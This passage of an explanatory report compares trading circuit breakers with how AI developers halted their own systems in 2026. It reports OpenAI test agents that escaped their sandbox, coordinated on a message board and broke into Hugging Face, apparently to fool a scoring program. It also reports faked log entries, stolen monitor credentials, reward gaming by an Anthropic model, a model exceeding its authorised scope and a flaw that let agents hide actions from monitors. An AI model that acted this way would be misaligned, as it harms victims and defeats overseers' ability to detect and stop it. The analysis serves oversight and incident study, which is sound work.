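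Selling began at 08:56:40 London time. At 09:07 the trader noticed that a risk figure was badly wrong, and at 09:10:30, after several attempts, cancelled the order. Detection took about ten of the fourteen minutes, and monitoring staff played no part in it. The team that monitored internal orders had handed its work to another desk at 08:48 because of staff leave. The covering desk didn't escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. When the market fell, its staff called colleagues across the bank and read the newswires to find out why. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled.

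### What the European exchanges did

Citigroup's orders reached exchanges in thirteen countries. Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* reported that Stockholm's main share index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes before recovering most of the loss. A fall that size in the S&P 500 would have halted every US exchange. Nasdaq Stockholm instead has guards on individual shares, each with its own threshold, which halt trading in a share if its price moves too far from the last trade or the day's opening. Like the US breakers that Knight's orders tripped, these guards let the seller keep trading other shares.

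Nasdaq Stockholm also let the trades stand. It explained in a statement quoted by Fortune (2022) that its own systems had worked properly and a customer had caused the fall. Citigroup lost $48 million. The exchange in Helsinki later fined Citigroup's European arm €350,000 (Finextra, *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*), and the two UK regulators fined the London firm a total of about £61.6 million.

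A firm can easily get around an exchange's limit by accident, as an earlier mistake at Citigroup shows. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a holding to Citigroup from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. A European exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. The desk noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first half, for 2 million shares, with no limit on price. By the time anyone noticed the rejected sale, the closing auction was over. The Prudential Regulation Authority put the loss at $2.7 million. Citigroup then changed its software to keep orders within each exchange's limit. That prevents this kind of mistake, but a huge mistaken order may now reach the exchange in pieces small enough for it to accept.

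### No authority can halt trading worldwide

Only Citigroup could have stopped the whole order at once. Each exchange could act only on its own market. The firm's regulators could punish it, but they were in Britain, which was not one of the thirteen countries affected. The British stock market was closed for a public holiday, so the regulators had no affected exchange at home to halt.

Even within the European Union, exchanges and other trading venues run their own circuit breakers under the supervision of national authorities. After the crash, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, issued guidance in 2023 on how to set them. *ESMA puts forward expectations towards effective circuit breaker implementation*, from Hungary's central bank, Magyar Nemzeti Bank, describes the guidance as principles for national authorities to enforce. Central authority is weaker still at the world level. The International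 Organization of Securities Commissions brings national regulators together and publishes standards, but it can't order an exchange to close.

It's unclear whether anyone should have the power to halt trading worldwide, since a mistaken halt would trap every investor at once. Whoever held that power would also need good information about the market. In March 2022 the London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading after the price jumped to record highs. *LME launches reporting of OTC positions after nickel chaos* (Jones, 2022) reported that it was difficult to piece together a full picture of traders' positions. ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, wanted better data on derivatives and a review of temporary halts. The data probably has to come first, because a body that doesn't know which positions traders hold has little basis for deciding when to halt all trading.

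### When one exchange halts and others stay open

An uncoordinated halt might simply move volatility to another market. In Subrahmanyam's model of a main market and a smaller one (*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, 1994), traders who expect the main market to halt may take their orders to the smaller one, where prices then become more volatile.

*Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (Clapham, Gomber and Panz, 2017) examined trading pauses on the German exchange Deutsche Börse during which other venues could keep trading the same shares. Trading on those venues fell during the pauses, and the paper found no sign that volatility had spread to them. High-speed traders accounted for much of the drop, evidently because they didn't want to trade without a price from the main exchange. The paper concluded that venues don't have to coordinate their circuit breakers as long as traders look to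 one dominant market when prices are under stress.

Traders waited for Deutsche Börse because its price was the one they trusted. But an AI agent's operator can switch to another company's model instead of waiting, so the German result is much less reassuring about AI than about fragmented stock markets.

### Can a breaker speed up the selling?

A common objection to circuit breakers is that traders can anticipate them. If the market is down 6% and trading stops at 7%, anyone who wants to sell today has a reason to sell immediately. Their selling pushes the price towards the threshold, which makes others hurry too. Economists call this the magnet effect. It appears in Subrahmanyam's model and in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024), in which a breaker makes prices more volatile and more likely to reach the threshold.

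The most striking case was in China, which in January 2016 introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Both thresholds tripped on the first day. They tripped again three days later, ending trading within half an hour of the opening, and the authorities suspended the breaker that night. The Chinese market was already weak, so some of the selling would have happened anyway, but prices fell quickly after each pause, as the magnet theory predicts.

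The American evidence suggests the opposite. Market-wide halts stopped US trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, and the World Federation of Exchanges studied the minutes around them. Global Trading reported that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they rush to get out before trading stops. Share returns also stabilized on average, according to Markets Media's *Circuit Breakers Effective for Managing Volatility* (2022). The federation is the exchanges' own trade body and four halts in one month are a small sample, so the study shouldn't settle the argument, though its finding about traders' behaviour is directly relevant.

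European data covers far more halts but concerns what happens after them. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), an ESMA working paper, examined circuit breakers that tripped between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments. Prices were significantly less volatile afterwards, according to Finextra's summary, *ESMA assesses impact of circuit breakers on price volatility*. This is good evidence that markets are calmer after a pause, but it can't rule out a rush to trade beforehand. The pause may also not be what calmed them, since prices often settle on their own after a sharp move.

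The gap between thresholds may explain part of the difference between China and the United States. After China's first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would shut the market for the day, so traders had little time to sell. The US thresholds are at least six points apart, so a trader who fails to sell before the first halt can reasonably expect to trade again in fifteen minutes.

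## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing took data and source code from Hugging Face, which blocked them without knowing whose they were. AI agents that break into a company's computers carry no equivalent of the identifier that links a stock order to its broker. OpenAI began stopping its test on 19 July for a reason other than the attack, and learned the next day that its own agents were the likely attackers.

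Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's account as of 16 July. On 26 August OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which includes a timeline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days.

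### The test, the agents and their motive

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without open internet access, and intended each agent to work alone.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had recently released to the public.

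The attack seems to have started with impossible tasks. In OpenAI's own testing, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET compared the attack to a student going to the teacher's house to steal the answer key.

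METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, believed instead that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Agents on the board had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the codes, without attacking Hugging Face.

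Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected in the same newspaper to describing the attack as an AI acting on its own. He thinks this description shifts blame away from the people at OpenAI who chose to switch off the safeguards. He has a point about responsibility, but nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. There was therefore no instruction to withdraw, and nobody could act to stop the attack until someone noticed it.

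### A two-day stop before the attack

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Knight's staff had not read their warning emails, but OpenAI's responders investigated this alert and traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

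On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded and disabled a shared server. Responders investigated the next day and found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, paused some evaluations and brought a rebuilt server online. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC, agents were on the internet again, about three hours after the start of the earliest run that METR examined.

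OpenAI did carry out a developer stop, but lifted it too early. Its staff had repaired the faults they found, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't understood the significance of the message board. The new runs gave persistent models the same impossible tasks. As far as the published accounts show, nobody outside OpenAI had a say in the restart. Stopping earlier, on 27 June, might not have helped much either if OpenAI had then restarted on the same terms.

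### Who knew what, and who acted

| Date (UTC) | Who knew what | Who could have stopped the agents | Who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders knew of suspicious activity in the test | OpenAI | Nobody |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI knew that agents had taken over a shared server | OpenAI | OpenAI, until it resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Nobody is on record as knowing that agents were on the internet | OpenAI | Nobody |
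| 11–12 July | Nobody is on record as knowing of the attack | OpenAI at the source; Hugging Face on its own systems | Nobody knowingly, though many runs ended on 12 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face knew of the attack but not its source | OpenAI at the source; Hugging Face on its own systems | Hugging Face, on its own systems |
| 16–17 July | The public knew of the attack; OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected | OpenAI | Nobody |
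| 19 July | OpenAI knew of a break-in on its own systems and linked it to ExploitGym | OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations | OpenAI | OpenAI blocked the test entirely |
| 21–29 July | The public knew that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

### Hugging Face's block

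The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. They ran their own commands there that afternoon and had administrator-level access to several groups of machines by the next morning. In the early hours of Monday 13 July, they downloaded private source code. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes a later Hugging Face account that puts the last attacker action the company could recover at 14:14 that day. Measured from the first extraction, the victim's stop time was about 58 hours.

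Hugging Face detected the attack with AI software that sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. Its staff then closed the flaws the agents had used, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face doesn't give the hour of detection, but on Thursday the 16th it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. If so, most of the 58 hours passed before detection, because the attack had run through a weekend. The company has since arranged for serious alerts to page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which is consistent with this timing.

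Much of the attack had died down before Hugging Face acted. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents probably stopped them, because they hadn't been discussing a shared deadline. OpenAI's list of events doesn't include the shutdown. The largest single reduction in the attack may therefore have been an accident, and enough agents kept running to take the source code a day later.

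The block kept the agents out of Hugging Face but didn't end their runs. METR describes one agent that got an error message, attributed it to an overloaded service and planned to wait for the service to recover. On the morning of 13 July, other agents took control of OpenAI's rebuilt server. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI got in touch, though some press accounts credit the two companies with containing it together. The dates support Help Net Security's account, since OpenAI first made contact at least two days after the last recorded action.

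### The compute providers and the government

A customer of Modal, a cloud company that rents out computing power, had put an application online that ran anyone's code without requiring a login, and the agents used it as a base. METR says that Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have the agents shut out. Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that nobody breached the company's platform and advises customers to require logins, but it doesn't mention cutting anything off. The record therefore doesn't confirm that the compute provider stopped the agents.

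Closing that application would have hindered the agents but not stopped them, because they already had another way onto the internet. The models were running in OpenAI's research environment, parts of which used a commercial cloud service. No published account describes the cloud provider noticing the attack or acting on it. The provider may have had little chance to do so, because a customer's test that has gone wrong can look much like ordinary work from outside.

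The companies and METR also describe no government official tracing the agents, ordering a stop or asking OpenAI for one. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* found it unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint once it knew the source. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asked on 3 August why the authorities weren't bringing charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. An investigation may have been under way in private, but it had no visible effect on how or when the agents stopped. US legislators later responded with bills.

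### OpenAI's stop at the source

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity on the company's research systems. Agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and nobody had yet connected this with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

At 14:43, during those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Just over an hour later, they had full control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used the credentials to interfere with the tool, but the same break-in could have disabled the alarm as well as the barrier. That would have been a common-cause failure, like Citigroup's.

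| Part of the stop time | Hugging Face's block | OpenAI's stop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to Hugging Face begins | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| Detection ends | Probably 13 July | 19 July, 12:03 |
| Decision ends | Not published | 19 July, between 12:03 and 17:37 |
| Execution | Last recovered attacker action on 13 July, 14:14 | First runs stopped from 19 July, 17:37 |
| Total | About 58 hours | About 205 hours |

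Detection took 199 of OpenAI's 205 hours, or 97%. Even that figure makes OpenAI look faster than it was, because the attack it detected on 19 July was a later one on OpenAI itself. The published times don't separate decision from execution, so OpenAI could have spent the remaining five and a half hours debating, finding the right runs or both.

OpenAI's shutdown also continued long after 17:37. On 20 July the company blocked ExploitGym from running and cut outbound network access for everything in that research environment. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference connected with the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more version that it had missed. Although OpenAI had full control of its own software, it needed ten days to be sure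 it had found every copy. It later paused some of its other training.

### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not which model the agents used or who ran them. It thought the model might be a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one. If it was open-weight, no developer could have stopped it. A government that wanted to issue a stop order that day would not have known whom to send it to.

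Part of the difficulty was analysing the evidence. Hugging Face first tried to sort through more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions with leading commercial AI models. The providers' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a company studying an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines and finished in hours what it said would usually take days. The filters don't explain why it took a week to trace the agents, but they show that a victim may also need an AI developer's cooperation to work out what happened.

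By 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this under 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

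It isn't clear when Hugging Face found that server name or whether anyone there recognised it. According to METR, Hugging Face's site had turned some agents away as bots on 10 July because their requests came from an OpenAI server. The evidence needed to trace the attack may therefore have been in Hugging Face's records for days. Hugging Face might have traced the attack sooner by asking OpenAI about that server, although OpenAI's staff would still have had to recognise the traffic as their own.

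Finding the credentials also took a good deal of luck. OpenAI found them because it was investigating the alert of 19 July, which concerned activity that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to look.

A layer that relies on the developer's report can't act until the developer knows about the attack. OpenAI knew on 20 July at the earliest, nine days after the first theft and nearly a week after the last recorded action inside Hugging Face, so a legal duty to report within an hour of discovery would have made no difference to the victim. Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement at least four days before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and had sent its request to Modal a week before. Authorities and cloud companies that act on a victim's evidence can start sooner, but until someone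 identifies the operator, they can close only the routes and accounts the agents are using.

### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI's main change to detection is to use chain-of-thought monitoring more widely. Monitoring software reads a model's written reasoning and its actions for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI had applied this mostly to internal coding work. It now also monitors training by trial and error and the evaluations of its frontier models, and it aims to extend monitoring to every job in which a model has access to tools.

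OpenAI has also changed its rules for responding to alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. Staff then carry out the 30-minute check that OpenAI described to Congress, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show by the end of it that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the staff on call had let a suspicious run continue. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the 12:03 alert would have come more than an hour and a half before the agents read the stored secrets.

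Several tools for carrying out a stop were unfinished in August. OpenAI was building a company-wide system to find and halt evaluations by type of job, agent or task, which might have shortened the search for leftover copies. It was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond. A new protocol will set out who may pause a run, isolate a system and approve a restart. OpenAI was assigning these basic decisions only after the attack, and the early restart on 7 July shows why it needed to.

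To prevent similar attacks, OpenAI has narrowed or removed its research systems' access to the outside world and put risky jobs behind two separate layers of network controls, saying that no single barrier should have to hold by itself.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents had been discussing their plans in writing for days. But a page would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and people at OpenAI had already seen a message board in May and June without stopping the runs.

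### What outside reviewers could not verify

No outside reviewer has published a check of OpenAI's stop. METR's agreement with OpenAI limited its investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, a period that ended six days before the stop began. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and wasn't asked to confirm it. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working on OpenAI's side to assist the company's lawyers.

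METR had unusually good access, but it couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems directly. It worked from about 1,300 records of agent runs that OpenAI supplied. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, though OpenAI could remove non-public information from the final report. METR stated that it found no sign that OpenAI had tampered with the records, and that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions without a note in the text.

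The agents were a less reliable source. About 7% of the runs contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to issue one command but ran another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI also copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.

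Most of the runs were too long for people to read in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the analysis. METR caught the model making errors and describing other agents' conduct too charitably, and admitted that it might have missed deliberate deception. The broad findings on scale and motive look sound, because they rest on thousands of messages and on reasoning that METR's researchers spot-checked. Exact figures, such as the share of agents that joined the attack, are less certain.

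No independent investigator has yet examined whether OpenAI's fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to establish whether the models learned this behaviour in particular training runs and whether a developer's countermeasures would reliably prevent it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

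## Developers pausing their own training and testing in 2026

After shutting down the test behind the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused parts of its ordinary training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did the same after its models broke into real computer systems. Both companies presented these pauses as their own decisions.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. The developer then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A set of tasks, with its tools and scoring program, is called an environment. RL is a sensible stage to pause because a model may run code and use tools while it trains, and because a badly designed environment can teach it to cheat.

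### OpenAI's pauses in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the Hugging Face attack, and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the higher of two danger levels in the company's safety policy. Astra was not involved in the attack.

Immediately after the attack came to light, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

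OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

Customers would have noticed little change during the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer products continued, and tbreak noted that existing services in the United Arab Emirates kept running because the pause covered training and not inference. OpenAI said that the security work had come at "great cost" but gave no figure. It estimated that its new monitoring requires about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, and this requirement will continue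 long after the pause.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability. Shortly before, OpenAI had made a smaller stop for a different reason, described in its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused their access, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

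### The September pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused RL training and internal inference on its frontier models. The company said it resumed both on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigured services, which let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says that it fixed these weaknesses, and that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. Training now runs without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes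 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, confirms that the company held the model back.

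The earlier Astra had done much better. In OpenAI's simulated tasks modelled on the Hugging Face attack, it never tried to break into the surrounding systems, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests. A good result for one version evidently doesn't guarantee the same for the next, so a developer has to repeat its safety tests for each new version and be prepared to cancel a release late.

### Anthropic's pauses

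On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models were running without their usual safeguards during cybersecurity tests, and an outside evaluator had mistakenly left them with internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company stopped in response.

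The developer paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. Before resuming, it built software that detects an escape attempt, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside evaluators to commit to new practices, such as checking that a sandbox is sealed and that the tasks can be solved. The second check is a good idea because impossible tasks seem to have helped start the attack on Hugging Face.

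Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some environments were waiting for manual review or better monitoring software. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, judged this pause smaller than OpenAI's two-week one. That may be right, but neither company has said how much training it stopped.

Two earlier stops were unrelated to break-ins. In February, a model called Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training environments.

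In April the company froze changes to its production RL environments for about a month because staff were adding environments faster than it could check them. It flagged problems in over 10% of the environments and reinstated those only after repairs.

| What stopped | Trigger | Duration | Who decided | Condition for restarting | Outside check of the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on the latest models intended for release | Hugging Face attack; signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | OpenAI | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring | None published |
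| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | Same | Until 28 August | OpenAI | New safety and security requirements in place | None published |
| OpenAI: RL and internal inference on frontier models | Research model reached the internet | 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Fixes after agents had attacked the defences | None published |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model strayed outside its authorised scope in tests | No new release date reported | OpenAI | Not published | None published |
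| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Models broke into real systems during tests | From late July; over by 31 August | Anthropic | New practices for evaluators | None published; METR review of the incidents planned |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Same | Several weeks, longer for some | Anthropic | New monitoring software; manual review for some | None published; METR review of the incidents planned |

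In their August posts, neither company named the people who made these decisions. OpenAI said in its November account that its safety determinations may go to its internal Safety Advisory Group for review, with oversight from a committee of its own board.

The US government knew of at least one delay in advance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. The official did not claim that the government had asked for the delay or would have to approve ending it.

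### What the companies had promised in writing

OpenAI's written commitment is its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to what a model can do. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. A model with Critical hacking capability can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

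OpenAI largely followed this rule with Astra. On 7 August, when it concluded that Astra might be Critical, it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. By 18 August, much of the work on Astra was on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and, in the same post, declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

The framework is a less obvious basis for the other pauses. The attack on Hugging Face came from weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment and from models that would exploit them, neither of which involves crossing a capability threshold. In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework.

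The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more explicit, requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

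Anthropic's scaling policy now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to stay in line with them only "where we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported a second condition, under which Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

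### How a pause comes to depend on rivals

Anthropic argues in its policy that a careful company that stops alone may leave the field to careless ones. In that case, it warns, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Suppose a company needs three months to build a safeguard. With a six-month lead, it can stop to build the safeguard and still be three months ahead, but with a one-month lead it would end up two months behind. A rule that requires a pause only in the first case depends on the size of the lead, even though the model is equally dangerous in both. A rival can therefore remove the company's duty to pause by training faster.

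The condition works even less well if everyone adopts it. Two companies that are level have no lead, so neither has to stop. If each instead promises to stop once it is confident that the other has, both can keep going while they wait for each other. Each company also has to guess how advanced its rivals' unreleased models are.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that the old promise gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would require costly safeguards or a pause. This criticism is reasonable, but a condition based on a company's lead has a similar weakness, because a company that wants to continue has a reason to decide that its lead is small.

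The old promise was also less binding than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not.

Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, even where its policy doesn't require it. Its pauses in July and August suggest that this freedom has some practical value. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly made its pause conditional on the other's, although their pauses probably overlapped, which would have reduced what each lost by pausing. Still, a pause of a few weeks is a weak test of the collective problem, because a company willing to lose two weeks may be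 much less willing to lose six months.

Stockbrokers don't face this choice because the market access rule requires every broker to keep its order checks on, even if a competitor switches them off. Anthropic wants something similar for AI, a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

### What only the developer could see and stop

Mythos Preview was still in training when it wrote notes to an imaginary reviewer, and only Anthropic held the records, so nobody outside the company could have caught the behaviour. OpenAI also found through its own tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was acting outside its authorised scope. A regulator waiting for visible harm would have learned of either problem much later, if at all.

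Developers can also act quickly once they know what is happening. OpenAI began its September pause on the day of the escape. In the earlier attack on Hugging Face, it took OpenAI nine days after the first theft to connect the attack with its own agents.

Developers can also pause selectively, because they know what each job does. OpenAI stopped training while customers kept using its products, and Anthropic could return one environment to service while keeping another shut. A government ordering a stop would probably need the developer's help to be as precise.

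But developers can miss problems in their own training and testing. Anthropic began looking for its own incidents only after its rival OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In September Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. Its staff had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty RL environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training for longer. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake in June when they let a suspicious test continue.

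### Who judged that it was safe to restart

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August under security rules it had written and judged itself. The rules included controls meant to prevent a single compromised job from reaching the internet on its own. Twenty-three days later, a research model reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI hasn't said that the model came from the restarted run, but the August work was supposed to prevent this kind of failure.

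OpenAI's own tests in September add to the doubts. One flaw its agents found was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the fault in their source code in February but hadn't released a new version, so the released version still had the flaw when OpenAI restarted in August. Thorough attacks on OpenAI's defences before the restart might have found the flaw, or might have missed it because nobody yet knew it was a security problem.

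The closest thing to an outside check was a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system by METR and Redwood Research from 21 July to 11 August, but the reviewers were not deciding whether training should resume. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher to OpenAI, and that the two found a flaw agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. They examined the system as it stood by 21 July, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from their public summary.

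Gina Neff, of the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight, according to tbreak. The phrase is a little unfair to pauses that delayed important research and exposed real flaws. Her question is harder to dismiss after training restarted on 1 October, which the public learned only three weeks later.

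Commercial pressure is harder to prove. No published document shows that either company restarted early to catch up with a competitor, and OpenAI gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But Anthropic's policy cites falling behind as a reason not to pause alone, and every extra week of checking delays a company's next model.

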